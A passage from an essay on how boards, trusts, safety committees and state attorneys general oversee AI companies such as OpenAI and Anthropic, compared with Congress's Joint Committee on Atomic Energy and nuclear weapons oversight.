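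Vacancies on the board had made a majority against Altman possible, but they also left only four directors to manage employees, investors and the press over a weekend. When Sutskever changed sides, the other three could still outvote him, but they had lost the director OpenAI's researchers were most likely to listen to.

### What Microsoft changed

Microsoft helped the staff revolt but did not start it. Scott had described the resignation threats as already widespread on the first weekend, and Nadella made his public offer only on Sunday night. Toner testified that the offer "significantly increased the credibility" of the staff's threats and strengthened Altman's position (Luciano-Adams, 2026, *Microsoft CEO Testifies in Oakland Trial, Defends Partnership with OpenAI*).

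She also said that it changed how the directors thought about the mission. Sutskever recalled executives warning at a meeting that OpenAI would be destroyed if Altman did not return, and that this would be inconsistent with its mission. Toner replied, in effect, that it would be consistent. The threat of mass resignations alone is unlikely to sway a director who holds that view, but Microsoft's offer meant the staff could continue much the same work outside the board's control.

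Nadella testified that the worst outcome would have been for OpenAI's staff to leave and join competitors, and that hiring them was not his preference. He did not openly threaten to withhold computing power, and on 19 November he said that Microsoft remained committed to the partnership (Nadella, 2023, *A statement from Microsoft Chairman and CEO Satya Nadella*). So although OpenAI depended on Microsoft's machines, the visible pressure on the board came through OpenAI's employees.

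Microsoft's part in choosing the new directors is easier to criticise, because an investor with no vote helped to screen the people who would oversee the company it had invested in. The day after the settlement, Meyer (2023) published *The OpenAI outcome is pretty ideal for Microsoft*. Nadella said that Altman had asked for his views and that the board was free to ignore them. None of the people Nadella suggested had a background in AI safety, because he did not think safety was the problem. One of them, Sue Desmond-Hellmann, joined the board in March 2024.

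### The bargaining power of AI staff

The $25 billion estimate shows how much the employees were worth to another employer. It was nearly twice what Microsoft had committed to OpenAI, and comes to about $32 million for each of the 770 staff, though senior researchers would presumably have received much more. A board that controls the models, the brand and the contracts still depends on employees who can leave and take with them the knowledge of how to build the next model. Microsoft's licence to OpenAI's technology would also have made the move easier, because the staff would not have had to start from nothing.

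Many employees had good alternatives besides Microsoft. Murati urged Nadella to show public support for the team so that researchers would not go to "Demis or Elon", meaning Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Musk. Going to those companies would have split the team up, whereas Microsoft offered to hire everybody.

It is harder to say how far money drove the signatures. A pending sale would have let employees cash in some of their shares, and a collapse would have endangered it. That gave staff with shares a strong reason to want the crisis over, and most people at the company would have known it. But loyalty to Altman, anger at an unexplained decision, or a wish to keep a successful team together could also have led employees to sign. Sutskever, who had shares, testified that he had not worried about losing them. His lawyer stopped him from saying what they were worth, and Sutskever thought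 OpenAI was probably paying his legal fees.

Signing the letter was also much easier than leaving, and refusing may have become more awkward once most colleagues had signed. Only a few people had resigned when the board gave way, so nobody knows how many of the 750 would have gone. The directors didn't know either when they had to decide, and under the dismissal threshold, even a moderate chance of a mass departure could have been enough to make them settle.

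Employees did not have this power over every issue they cared about. OpenAI disbanded its Superalignment team, which worked on controlling future AI, soon after Sutskever left in May 2024. Rosie Campbell, who worked on preparing for AGI, testified that OpenAI dissolved her team at the end of that year, and she then resigned. OpenAI did not reverse either decision. There were fewer safety researchers, they left at different times, and no investor had offered to rebuild their work elsewhere. Staff can overturn a board's decision when nearly all of them want the same thing as the chief executive and a large investor. They have much less power when a minority objects to what management is doing, which is when outsiders would most want their help.

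### Was the reversal a correction?

There is a good case that the directors were wrong and that everyone else corrected the mistake. They removed Altman, the head of a company with hundreds of employees, without hearing his side and based on a memo whose claims they had not properly checked. Within a day or so they were discussing a merger with a competitor. Almost the whole staff objected, including the executive whose complaints had helped start the process. Sutskever, one of the four directors who had removed Altman, changed his mind within days. He called his reversal "a Hail Mary" to save OpenAI from destruction, according to Piedmont Exedra's *Musk v. Altman Day 9* (2026). WilmerHale later found nothing that required the dismissal.

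The board's power was also troubling in itself. IAI's *We need to democratize AI* called it alarming that a company and everyone its products affect should be at the mercy of four people who had barely explained themselves. On this view, the employees supplied some of the accountability that OpenAI's structure lacked. A board that answers to nobody can make serious mistakes, and a mission to benefit humanity does not make its members good judges of a chief executive.

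Those arguments show that the process was poor, but they are less convincing as a defence of Altman's conduct, because the reversal did not depend on any finding about it. The settlement came on 21 November, before the new board hired WilmerHale on 8 December. Employees who had not seen the memo could hardly have judged whether its claims were true. Sutskever said he changed sides because the company might fall apart, which does not imply that he thought Altman had been honest.

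The directors complained about candour, saying they could no longer believe what the chief executive told them. A finding that no unsafe product prompted the dismissal does not rebut that complaint. David Schizer, a former dean of Columbia Law School whom Musk's side paid to testify, argued that a board cannot accept false statements about a safety review even if the model turns out to be safe. He was assuming facts that Musk's lawyers still had to prove, but the principle is sound because a board depends on management for most of what it knows.

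The directors may well have been right to worry about Altman's candour but wrong about how to act on it. Even if they were wrong about both, the episode is bad news for oversight. The board reversed its decision under pressure from a unified staff and an investor ready to hire them, and that pressure would have worked much the same way against a well-founded dismissal.

### Where the board fell short

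Of the four conditions an overseer must meet, the board came closest to meeting the one on sanctions. It could dismiss Altman, the strongest sanction available, and it did. The dismissal took effect immediately, and for a weekend the directors chose who ran OpenAI. They apparently had no milder sanction ready. They could have ordered an outside investigation while Altman stayed in his job, or required the safety board to report to them directly. Such steps would have given the staff less reason to revolt, but they would also have given Altman the warning that Sutskever feared.

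The board had poor information. It had to rely on warnings from two executives, and it could not monitor the company well enough to verify them. One of the executives then withdrew her support and the other switched sides, so the board lost both its sources and the argument. The new board created an anonymous whistleblower hotline, which should make it easier for staff to raise concerns but does less to help directors check whether those concerns are true.

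The board's record on competence is mixed. Toner had studied AI policy and Sutskever was one of the field's leading scientists, so the four directors were unusually well equipped to understand what OpenAI was building. They knew much less about investigating a chief executive or preparing a company for a change of leader. After the settlement, the board's strengths were roughly reversed. The directors who joined in November 2023 and March 2024 had run or advised large organisations, but Campbell testified that she was concerned the replacements lacked the same safety experience.

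The board's clearest failure was that three of the four directors who dismissed Altman lost their own seats. IMD's *OpenAI the future is looking great for AI, less so for humanity* (2023) notes that all three were known to be concerned about AI's possible harms. The board kept its legal powers, and the new directors could in principle have dismissed Altman too, but any later OpenAI director who considers voting to remove a chief executive knows what happened to those three.

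A single case cannot show how much each cause contributed, because they all arose in the same five days. Perhaps a board with a clear public explanation and a committed successor would have held out despite Microsoft's offer. Cases like this one become famous because they go wrong, whereas a board that quietly persuades a chief executive to delay a launch leaves no public record. The OpenAI crisis is therefore weak evidence of how often boards succeed. It does show that undisputed legal control, directors without shares and a written mission are not enough on their own for a board to prevail.

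The result might also be different at a project with a large lead. In 2023 OpenAI's researchers could move to several companies that did similar work. If no rival came close, researchers would have fewer attractive places to go, and the board would have less to fear from their leaving, unless an investor again held a licence to the technology. As AI takes over more of the research, a mass resignation would threaten both the board and the chief executive less.

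## What can company boards and trusts do now?

Since 2023 the two strongest developers, OpenAI and Anthropic, have changed the rules on who can overrule their managers. A nonprofit still controls OpenAI's business, and two state attorneys general now hold OpenAI to written conditions. A trust chooses most of Anthropic's directors. At Google, Meta and xAI, founders keep control through their votes, and independent directors have little power to oppose them.

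### OpenAI's foundation and safety committee

In 2024 OpenAI planned to end its nonprofit's control over its business. Kathy Jennings, the attorney general of Delaware, where OpenAI is incorporated, opened a review that October. According to the Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025), she and California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, pressed the company to change its plan, and it agreed to leave the nonprofit in control.

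In the restructuring, which went ahead in October 2025, OpenAI's business became a public benefit corporation, whose directors must weigh a stated public purpose alongside the stockholders' financial interests. The nonprofit, now the OpenAI Foundation, controls it. Bonta told Fortune (2025) that his office would "not be in court opposing" the plan. Both attorneys general obtained commitments in return. The California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025), which OpenAI signed, contains the fuller list.

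Under the memorandum, the foundation's board alone appoints the corporation's directors, and it can remove them. The corporation also needs the foundation's written approval to change its mission or agree to a takeover. It needs the same approval to create new shares that carry votes on directors, with an exception for acquisitions. Without this rule, the corporation could bring in new voters to outnumber the foundation. The foundation has these rights only while it keeps a special class of shares, and its board decides whether to give those shares up.

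The two boards share most of their members, which weakens the foundation's oversight. Delaware gave OpenAI a year to have at least two foundation directors who do not serve on the corporation's board. A foundation majority that wanted to remove everyone on the corporation's board might therefore have to remove its own members. Directors with both roles must take yearly training on keeping their duties apart, but the corporation's chief compliance officer helps give it.

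The foundation's safety and security committee can require changes to a model, or halt its release, even if OpenAI's own risk thresholds would allow the release. The committee can therefore act on its own judgement without first proving that anybody broke a rule. Halting one launch is the kind of milder, easier-to-use sanction that the 2023 board lacked.

The corporation's directors may consider only the mission, not the stockholders' financial interests, when they decide safety and security issues. Not For Private Gain, a campaign that opposed the original restructuring plan, calls this "a critical foundational requirement". It points out that the attorneys general count every decision of the safety committee as a safety and security issue. If the committee stops a launch, the directors cannot lawfully object that the delay costs too much.

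The committee's chair, the computer scientist Zico Kolter, is not allowed to sit on the corporation's board, but he can attend all its meetings and receives everything that its directors regularly receive. This is an improvement on having to ask for documents. But Kolter still sees only what management chooses to bring to the board, the same weakness that troubled the directors in 2023.

The committee reviews how OpenAI develops models as well as how it deploys them, but the strongest measure named in the memorandum is halting a release. This leaves a further gap that would matter more for a leading project. If such a project uses its best system internally to speed up its own research, there may be no release to halt. The committee could perhaps demand other safeguards in that case, but it is unclear whether "mitigation measures" would include stopping a training run.

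Bonta's office has its own rights under the memorandum. OpenAI must warn it at least 21 days before the foundation consents to a change of control, a change to the corporation's mission or a material cut in the foundation's rights. The 21 days do not start until the office has all the material facts, and the foundation pays for any experts the office hires. Senior managers must be available to meet every quarter. If the two sides disagree about the terms, a San Francisco court decides.

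The notice gives the attorney general time to prepare a lawsuit, but no veto. Twenty-one days is not long, given that Jennings spent more than a year on the restructuring with help from outside lawyers and an investment bank.

### Anthropic's trust

Anthropic has been a public benefit corporation for years. *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, 2023) describes the trust as an addition meant to commit the company to safety while still letting investors profit. Anthropic argued that the corporate form alone would not do this, because it permits directors to consider the public interest without making them accountable to the public.

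The trust owns a single share with no claim on profits. In its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the filing for its public share offering, Anthropic describes the trustees as financially disinterested and says that they can elect and remove a majority of the board. That means four of the seven directors. Zinner explains in *Anthropic After the IPO* (2026) that existing trustees choose new ones by majority vote, after notifying a committee of Anthropic's board. Trustees serve one-year terms, which they can renew indefinitely.

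In October 2026 the trust had four members (Lichtenberg, *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk*, 2026): Neil "Buddy" Shah, the head of a global health charity; Richard Fontaine, who runs a national security think tank; Ben Bernanke, a former chairman of the Federal Reserve; and Christopher Stubbs, a Harvard physicist. They are distinguished and would be hard to intimidate, but none is known mainly for work on AI safety. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (2026), the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz writes that the trust looks like "a good governance body, not an AI safety body".

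The fifth seat had been empty since August, when its previous holder, the former California judge Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, left to become Anthropic's first chief global affairs officer (Kahn 2026, *Anthropic adds Harvard astrophysicist Chris Stubbs to the trust*). The prospect of such a job can serve as the side payment in Tirole's model of supervision, though there is no evidence that it affected Cuéllar's work as a trustee. A waiting period of a few years between the two roles would remove most of that temptation.

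Trustees have no authority over daily management or strategy (Popular AI, 2026, *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude*). They advise the company's leaders and otherwise act through the directors they choose. They are also entitled to advance warning of certain actions. *Anthropic's corporate structure* (loops, LessWrong, 2026) lists two from the company's charter as examples, handing over a sufficiently capable model and transferring most of the shares. The directors chosen by the trust could then try to vote the action down.

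Outsiders cannot fully judge these powers. According to Bilanz's *Wer bei Anthropic vor dem Börsengang wirklich mitbestimmt* (2026), a German version of a *Wall Street Journal* article, the trust can block major decisions, but Anthropic had not disclosed the rules it operates under as of 22 October. loops found that the charter refers to a voting agreement, also unpublished, that might limit whom the trust can appoint.

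The trust has also been slow to use the power it certainly has, which is to appoint directors. Jay Kreps, one of its four directors, resigned in May 2026, only weeks after Vas Narasimhan had filled the last of the four seats. By early October the trustees had not replaced Kreps. That left three directors chosen by the trust and three chosen by stockholders, and under the charter at the time the chief executive broke ties unless he had a conflict of interest. So for more than four months the trust's directors could not have outvoted the others on an ordinary question. The chief executive would presumably have had a conflict on a motion to dismiss him, but a tied motion would have failed anyway.

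### What the share offering changed

Anthropic sold shares to the public in November 2026. As part of the offering, it gave its seven co-founders a special share that carries 50.1% of the vote on general stockholder matters, no matter how many other shares exist. Those matters include electing the three directors whom the trust does not choose. Before the offering, outside investors picked one of those three.

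Lichtenberg describes two limits on the founders' share. If most of the founders cannot agree on how to use it, its votes follow those of the public stockholders. It also lapses if, for 90 days, fewer than three of the seven founders remain in the company that holds it. The trust's share has no expiry date, so the trust would gain relative power as the founders left.

The offering did not change the trust's right to four seats, but it came with another class of shares for employees, who can vote on a few limited matters. In September, Business Standard's *Anthropic seeks 50.1% voting control for co-founders ahead of IPO* (2026) described the employees' votes as tie-breaking votes on some corporate issues. Mowshowitz reads the final arrangement as letting the founders and employees together overrule the trust.

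When Anthropic first described the trust, it explained that a large enough supermajority of stockholders could change it without the trustees' consent. loops could not find this override in the charter as it stood in September 2026 and concluded that it must be in the unpublished trust agreement.

If Mowshowitz is right, Anthropic's staff could vote with the founders to override the trust, without threatening to leave as OpenAI's staff did in 2023. There is a reasonable argument for this, since the trustees choose their own successors and somebody ought to be able to correct them. But the override belongs to the managers the trust exists to check and the employees who work for them. In a dispute over a popular founder, trustees would have to expect that their decision might be overturned.

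The arrangement protects the trust better against investors. Amazon holds 14.6% of Anthropic and Google 13.4%, but neither has a general vote, and nor do the chip and computing suppliers that bought shares in November. But an investor can have influence without a vote, as Microsoft did at OpenAI in 2023. Zinner notes that Anthropic's suppliers have contractual rights over financing, deliveries and unpaid rent, but adds that this does not prove they have used those rights as pressure.

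The size of the contracts could make directors cautious about a long halt to new models. Anthropic has committed to spend roughly $900 billion, nearly all of it on computing, and about $70.7 billion falls due in the twelve months from the end of September 2026. A long halt would make the later bills harder to pay. But the company expects to keep about $117 billion from the offering, enough to cover the first year's payments without any revenue from customers. A director who wanted to delay a launch by a few months could reasonably argue that Anthropic can afford it.

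### Google, Meta and xAI

Larry Page and Sergey Brin, Google's founders, hold a little over half of the votes at its parent company, Alphabet. Mark Zuckerberg has about three-fifths of the votes at Meta. Elon Musk controls SpaceX, which now owns xAI.

The independent directors of these companies can demand information, hire their own lawyers and resign in public. They can usually also legally dismiss the chief executive. But the founders, as controlling stockholders, can replace directors who displease them and so could get a dismissal reversed. The White House Accord of September 2026 commits its six signatories to board committees on AI risk. Where founders hold most of the votes, members of those committees will still depend on the founders for their seats.

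xAI also shows how little a stated purpose is worth without a separate body to defend it. Musk set it up in 2023 as a public benefit corporation, and by May 2024 it had dropped that status.

DeepMind, the London laboratory that Google bought in 2014, tried to get stronger protection. Its founders got Google to promise an ethics board as part of the sale. They then spent years negotiating for more legal independence, including a structure like those nonprofits use, because they thought no single company should control very powerful AI. *The Wall Street Journal* reported in May 2021 that Google had ended the talks without an agreement. DeepMind remained a subsidiary, and in 2023 Google merged it with its other main AI laboratory.

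DeepMind's founders had most of their bargaining power before they sold. Afterwards Google owned the laboratory, paid its researchers and supplied its computers, and it could refuse the founders' requests without losing anything. Attorneys General Jennings and Bonta were in a much better position with OpenAI, which could hardly complete its restructuring while they fought it in court.

| Overseer | What lets it act | What it can learn | Strongest sanction | Who can remove or weaken it |
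|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI Foundation's board | Its own decision, or a request to approve a takeover, a new mission or new voting shares | Largely what the corporation's board learns, through shared directors | Removing the corporation's directors | Its own members, by giving up the foundation's special shares |
| OpenAI's safety and security committee | Its own judgement, even when a model is within OpenAI's risk thresholds | What the corporation's board receives, through the committee's chair | Halting a release | The foundation's board, after notice to California |
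| Attorneys general of Delaware and California (OpenAI only) | Notice of a major change, or suspicion of a breach | For California, regular meetings and all material facts about a notified change | A lawsuit | Nobody at OpenAI; California's agreement ends only if both sides consent |
| Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust | Its own decision, or notice of certain major actions | Advance notice of those actions; Anthropic had not published the full rules by late October 2026 | Removing four of the seven directors | A supermajority of stockholders under the original design; founders and employees together, on Mowshowitz's reading |
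| Independent directors at Alphabet, Meta and SpaceX | A question that reaches the board | A director's ordinary access to company information | Dismissing the chief executive, if the founders allow it to stand | The founders, by replacing them |

### Who can enforce a mission in court?

A charity's beneficiaries usually cannot sue it just because it has strayed from its purpose. OpenAI's beneficiaries are, in the Delaware department's words, "all of humanity", which is too large a group for each member to bring a case. The law therefore gives the job of enforcing the charity's purpose to state attorneys general, who represent the beneficiaries in Delaware and supervise charitable assets in California. Bonta, California's attorney general, reserved all his rights in his memorandum, so he could still sue if OpenAI misled his office or broke its commitments.

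Attorneys general are well placed to withstand a conflict with a company because it can't dismiss them or cut their budgets. But they are also politicians, and their states benefit from the companies they supervise. A state that wants a company to stay has a reason to avoid pushing it too hard. The California memorandum opens with OpenAI's thousands of jobs and more than a billion dollars a year of benefit to the state. Its first commitment, ahead of any about safety, is about keeping OpenAI's headquarters in California.

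Musk, a co-founder and early donor, sued to enforce OpenAI's mission, but he lost in May 2026 because the jury found he had waited too long to sue. The verdict did not settle whether OpenAI's leaders had betrayed its charitable purpose, or what they owed to people who gave money for that purpose. It also does not stop an attorney general, who was not a party to the case, from raising the same questions. But it shows that a private plaintiff can spend years and a lot of money on a lawsuit without getting an answer to the main question.

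Anthropic has no charity above it, so attorneys general do not supervise its mission as they do OpenAI's. Stockholders with enough shares in a Delaware public benefit corporation can sue if directors fail to balance profit against the public purpose. In a private company they need 2% of the total, which was worth about $19 billion at Anthropic's May 2026 valuation of $965 billion. In a listed company, $2 million worth of shares is enough, or roughly 22,500 shares at the 20 November price of $88.91.

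The offering thus created many more potential plaintiffs, such as a small pension fund or a campaign group with a wealthy backer. They would still find it hard to win, because Delaware law protects directors who make an informed decision without a personal interest in it, unless no sensible person would approve that decision. A court might act against a board that ignored safety completely, but it would be very unlikely to overturn a board's judgement that a model's benefits outweighed its risks.

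### Powerless, or quietly effective?

Critics say that these bodies have no real power until they have won a dispute. Robert Weissman, of the consumer group Public Citizen, told The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025) that the nonprofit's control over OpenAI "is illusory", because there was no evidence that it had ever imposed its values on the business. The nonprofit's board arguably tried to do so in November 2023, when it dismissed Altman, but he was reinstated within days, which supports Weissman's point.

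The usual reply is that good oversight seldom becomes public, and that an open confrontation is a sign it has already failed. On this view, managers who know that a committee can halt a release will bring it a safer plan, or fix a problem when the chair raises it in private. A trust that never removes a director may have chosen good ones.

Effective and powerless committees can both stay silent for years, so silence tells outsiders very little. Suppose an observer thinks a committee is equally likely to be effective or powerless. Suppose too that an effective committee has a 10% chance each year of doing something that becomes public, while a powerless one never does. After one silent year, the observer should still think there is about a 47% chance that the committee is effective. After five, the figure is about 37%. People who start out trusting these bodies can therefore go on trusting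 them for a long time, and silence gives sceptics no reason to change their minds.

There is no public record of OpenAI's safety committee or Anthropic's trust stopping or delaying a model. Kolter told the Associated Press in November 2025 that his committee could ask for a delay until OpenAI met certain conditions. He would not say whether it had ever halted or changed a release, because its proceedings are confidential.

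The attorneys general had the best recorded success, keeping the nonprofit in control of OpenAI. They had formal power and a year to negotiate, and OpenAI badly wanted to complete a deal. A safety committee has a much harder job when a launch is a week away and a competitor is about to release something similar. The episode is therefore good evidence that officials can shape a company's structure when the company needs their cooperation, but weaker evidence that anyone could stop a dangerous model in time.

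Small facts about how these bodies behave are more informative than their silence. For example, Anthropic's trustees left a board seat empty for months, when filling it would have restored their majority. This suggests that they did not expect to need the votes soon, though it may just mean that good candidates are hard to find. A committee could settle much of the argument about whether it affects releases by publishing how many it had reviewed and how many it had delayed or changed. If confidentiality is the obstacle, it could publish the details a year or two later, when they would no longer help a competitor.

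## Did Congress control the nuclear weapons programme?

Company directors know mostly what managers tell them. Congress largely avoided this problem with the nuclear weapons programme, even though the programme was far more secret than any AI laboratory. Its Joint Committee on Atomic Energy, which existed from 1946 to 1977, wrote the laws governing American nuclear weapons and came to know more about them than almost anyone outside the executive branch. The committee used its knowledge and legislative power mainly to expand the programme.

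### How the committee worked

During the Second World War, Congress barely oversaw the atomic bomb project. Officials hid its money in the budgets of several agencies, and the chairmen of four committees approved the spending on behalf of the rest of Congress. The Atomic Energy Act of 1946 created a civilian Atomic Energy Commission with five members to run the programme. It also created a joint committee of nine senators and nine representatives to oversee the commission.

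The committee's first advantage was exclusive jurisdiction. According to *9/11 Commission Recommendations*, a 2004 history by the Congressional Research Service, every bill that dealt mainly with atomic energy went to the joint committee. No other permanent joint committee in modern times could write legislation. If the House and Senate passed different versions of one of its bills, the committee's members negotiated the compromise.

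The committee also had a legal right to information. The act required the commission to keep it "fully and currently informed". The word "currently" mattered because the committee insisted on hearing about decisions while they were still pending. In 1954 Congress extended the duty to the Department of Defense and told every other agency to answer the committee's questions about atomic energy. The committee had a larger staff than most to read the answers, averaging about 20 people at a time when the law allowed most committees four professionals and six clerks.

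The committee's powers over the commission grew. From 1951 the commission had to submit certain plans to the committee, such as plans to share secret data with another country, and then wait 30 days so that Congress could block them. By 1963 all the commission's activities needed an authorisation bill, which the committee wrote. The committee's senators also questioned nominees to the commission, and in 1958 they approved John McCone as its chairman only after he assured them that he shared their view of how to run it.

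The scholars Green and Rosenthal, who studied the committee in 1961, thought it was probably the most powerful in the history of Congress. But it took years for the committee to get the information it was entitled to. *Atomic Shield*, the commission's official history by Hewlett and Duncan, recounts that in September 1949, three years after the act, the committee still did not have figures for the stockpile of bombs.

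That same month, the committee was among the last to learn that the Soviet Union had tested an atomic bomb on 29 August. By 14 September, most of the American officials who had seen the evidence were convinced. The commissioners worried about breaking their duty to inform the committee, but President Truman decided to hold the news back and took responsibility for the decision. He told the chairman, Senator Brien McMahon, on 22 September. The other members heard the next morning, just before the press did, and by one estimate 300 people already knew.

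### The hydrogen bomb

In July 1949 McMahon had told the defence secretary that the country could never have enough atomic bombs, though he did not know how many it had. After the Soviet test, the commission's chairman, David Lilienthal, told the committee that speeding up existing plans would be an adequate response. McMahon disagreed and read out a report by the committee's staff director, William Borden, which called for many more bombs and a concerted effort to build a thermonuclear weapon, or hydrogen bomb, which scientists called the "Super".

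Supporters of the weapon soon met with members of the committee. On 10 October the physicists Ernest Lawrence and Luis Alvarez had lunch with McMahon and another member, and all four left more convinced than before. Three members then visited the Los Alamos weapons laboratory, where Edward Teller, the weapon's main scientific champion, made sure to meet them. J. Robert Oppenheimer, who had led Los Alamos during the war, described the committee's mood in a letter to a colleague: "We must have a super, and we must have it fast."

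Oppenheimer chaired the General Advisory Committee, the Atomic Energy Commission's panel of scientific advisers. In its report of 30 October (General Advisory Committee, 1949), the panel estimated that a concerted effort had a better than even chance of producing the hydrogen bomb within five years. But no member would endorse making it a high priority. The advisers explained that the bomb's power had no upper limit, so using it would mean killing vast numbers of civilians. Six of the eight members present said it "should never be produced". The other two, Enrico Fermi and Isidor Rabi, wanted the president to invite other countries to join a pledge not to build it.

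Three of the five commissioners also opposed going ahead for the time being. They gave their reasons in *Chairman of the United States Atomic Energy Commission (Lilienthal) to President Truman* (1949), a memorandum that Lilienthal sent to the White House in November. The first reason it listed for why the president had to decide quickly was that the joint committee was preparing to act within weeks. The committee could make it very hard for Truman to delay, even though it could not order the weapon itself.

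McMahon argued the opposite that month in *Chairman of the Joint Committee on Atomic Energy (McMahon) to President Truman*. His best argument was that the advisers contradicted themselves by calling the Super uniquely terrible while also saying that ordinary atomic bombs were enough to retaliate against it. McMahon calculated that destroying 1,000 square miles would take either one Super or about 143 ordinary bombs. He saw no moral difference between one huge explosion and many smaller ones that did the same damage, and he thought a Soviet promise would be worthless without inspection. He wrote that catastrophe was "all but certain" if the Soviet Union got the weapon first.

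Truman sided with the hydrogen bomb's supporters on 31 January 1950. In public he said only that he had told the Atomic Energy Commission to continue its work, but in March he secretly ordered an all-out effort, according to The New York Review of Books.

The committee was one of several forces behind this decision. Lewis Strauss, one of the five commissioners, told Truman in *Letter to President Harry S Truman* (1949) that he believed his own memorandum had started the debate. The Joint Chiefs of Staff (1949) advised that it would be "intolerable" for the Soviet Union to have the weapon if the United States did not. Hewlett and Duncan write of a "military-Congressional alliance". Given that pressure and the shock of the Soviet test, Truman might well have made the same choice without McMahon.

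McMahon may also have been right. Soviet physicists were already working on thermonuclear weapons, so American restraint might not have stopped them. He expected success as early as 1952, and the United States did test its first full thermonuclear device that November, though with a design nobody had thought of in 1949. He also wanted Truman to explain the weapon to the world at the United Nations, which suggests he wasn't hiding behind secrecy.

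An overseer can do its job properly and still conclude that a project should go faster, but it is worrying that nobody in Congress was well placed to argue against doing so. Aghion and Tirole's model predicts that an informed superior will pick the option it prefers, and the joint committee usually preferred a larger programme. Because the committee had exclusive jurisdiction, the advisers had no rival committee to appeal to.

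### Borden and the case against Oppenheimer

Borden left the committee in 1953. That November he wrote to J. Edgar Hoover, the head of the FBI, that Oppenheimer was "more probably than not" a Soviet agent. He said he had reached this opinion through years of studying classified evidence, and his job on the committee had given him unusual access to it.

President Eisenhower responded by cutting Oppenheimer off from nuclear secrets. After hearings in 1954, a security board found Oppenheimer loyal but voted two to one against restoring his clearance, and the commission upheld that result. The charges included his opposition to the hydrogen bomb. In 2022 the US energy secretary cancelled the decision because the process had been flawed.

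Borden wrote the letter as a private citizen, so the committee was not directly to blame for it. The committee and Oppenheimer's panel had once had cordial relations. Borden described their meeting in April 1949 as "highly successful", according to Brotherhood of the Bomb's *Notes for Chapter Eleven*. Senator Clinton Anderson, a later chairman of the committee, held it against Strauss that he had failed to defend Oppenheimer.

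Still, the episode shows a danger of giving an overseer wide access to secrets. The same notes record that Lilienthal gave McMahon the commission's dossiers on people it had investigated in 1948. Members and staff who can read such files can use them against the project's critics as well as its managers. After 1954, any scientist thinking of advising against a weapon knew that the advice might later count as evidence of unreliability. This probably made the committee's job harder, since it relied on experts to tell it things it did not want to hear.

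### Selling nuclear power

The committee was just as enthusiastic about civilian reactors. From 1955 it pressed the commission to develop nuclear power faster, and from 1957 it used its authorisation bills to start projects that the administration opposed. It rejected budget ceilings that would have ruled out programmes it wanted. Two of its members, Melvin Price and Clinton Anderson, gave their names to the 1957 act that capped the nuclear industry's liability for accidents.

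Green and Rosenthal thought the committee's "positive sense of mission" was its most distinctive feature. This sense of mission made the committee effective, because members who agreed on their goal rarely split, and Congress almost always followed them when they were united. But it also made the committee unlikely to ask whether the country was building reactors too quickly. The commission had the same conflict, since it both promoted and regulated nuclear power.

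The joint committee often pushed the commission further than the commission wanted to go, so it was not quite a captured overseer, one that comes to serve the body it oversees. Representative Craig Hosmer, a member of the committee, complained in 1960 that there was "only a shadowy and blurred understanding" of which body decided what. When Senator Stuart Symington joined the committee in 1971, he was shocked by how closely it worked with the commission and the Pentagon. He was especially disturbed by the influence of Admiral Hyman Rickover, who ran the navy's nuclear propulsion programme and wanted billions of dollars for it.

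By then the committee had shared in the programme's decisions for about two decades, so it was poorly placed to criticise choices it had helped to make.

### A well-informed committee in an uninformed Congress

Symington had joined the committee because he could not get information anywhere else. He had spent 18 years on the Senate Armed Services Committee and was also a senior member of the Foreign Relations Committee. Yet until 1971 he did not know how many nuclear weapons the armed forces had, where they were or how the Pentagon bought them. The military had refused to tell his Foreign Relations subcommittee where it kept weapons overseas.

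In July 1974 Symington introduced a bill to make the joint committee's senators report to the full Senate twice a session. The committee replaced it with a milder version that required one report a year to each house, using unclassified material as far as possible. In the Office of Management and Budget's *Enrolled Bill S. 3802* (1974), the file prepared for President Ford before he signed the bill, officials explained that many members of Congress "feel inadequately informed" about nuclear energy.

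The committee pointed out that it already published a great deal, including hearing records and annual lists of its publications. The commission thought the bill was unnecessary for the same reason. Both had a point, but a long list of hearing transcripts was little help to a senator who wanted to know what had changed that year and whether to worry, and most members of Congress had neither the clearance nor the time to find out.

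Congress had very little choice, because the House and Senate normally received one agreed bill from a committee that had already settled most disputes with the executive branch in private. All 535 legislators controlled the programme in principle, but they relied on the judgement of the committee's 18 members and had no easy way to tell whether that judgement was good.

### Why Congress abolished the committee

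In the early 1970s more people began to worry about reactor safety, nuclear waste and the spread of weapons to other countries. Some of the committee's members lost their enthusiasm for nuclear power. In 1974 Congress abolished the Atomic Energy Commission and split its work between a regulator and a research agency, and the House gave another committee a share in overseeing civilian nuclear energy.

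In 1976 the campaign group Common Cause called the joint committee a "huckster for the nuclear power industry". House Democrats stripped it of its powers in January 1977, and Congress abolished it that August. The committee fell because it had been too close to the nuclear programme when the public changed its mind, not because it had stood up to the programme.

In 2004 the 9/11 Commission named the Joint Committee on Atomic Energy as a model. The commission thought congressional oversight of intelligence was "dysfunctional" because responsibility was scattered. A single committee of both houses, with its own legislative power and access to secrets, seemed to offer a solution.

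Congress did not adopt the idea, and the Congressional Research Service gave good reasons to doubt that it would work again. The House and Senate intelligence committees already had the right, in the same words, to be kept "fully and currently informed", but had not become nearly as powerful as the joint committee. The Supreme Court had also ruled in 1983 that Congress could not block executive decisions by a simple resolution, so a new committee would lack one of the old one's best tools. Above all, the joint committee had gained much of its power because presidents and other legislators let it, and few members of Congress would leave terrorism to 18 colleagues.

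The 9/11 commission was trying to solve problems of information and coordination, and the joint committee has a strong record on both. That record would be a much weaker argument for using a committee to restrain an agency, including one that developed AI.

### What Congress knew of the war plans

The number of weapons does not show when or where the military would use them. In 1949 even the Atomic Energy Commission could not take part in planning. Defence Secretary Louis Johnson argued that the commission, as the "producer" of weapons, should have no say in how many the military, as the "consumer", needed. Borden asked in his staff report that September whether the plans covered military as well as industrial targets in the Soviet Union, so he had presumably not seen them.

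The 1954 act gave the joint committee a right to know about the Pentagon's "utilization" of atomic energy, a term broad enough to include war plans. But Congress as a whole paid little attention to those plans. *How Congress Can Stop Worrying and Learn to Govern the Bomb* (Garamendi, 2026), by a Democratic congressman from California, quotes the nuclear specialist Amy Woolf, who found that legislators mostly debated money for particular weapons and seldom questioned the strategy behind them or the plans for using them.

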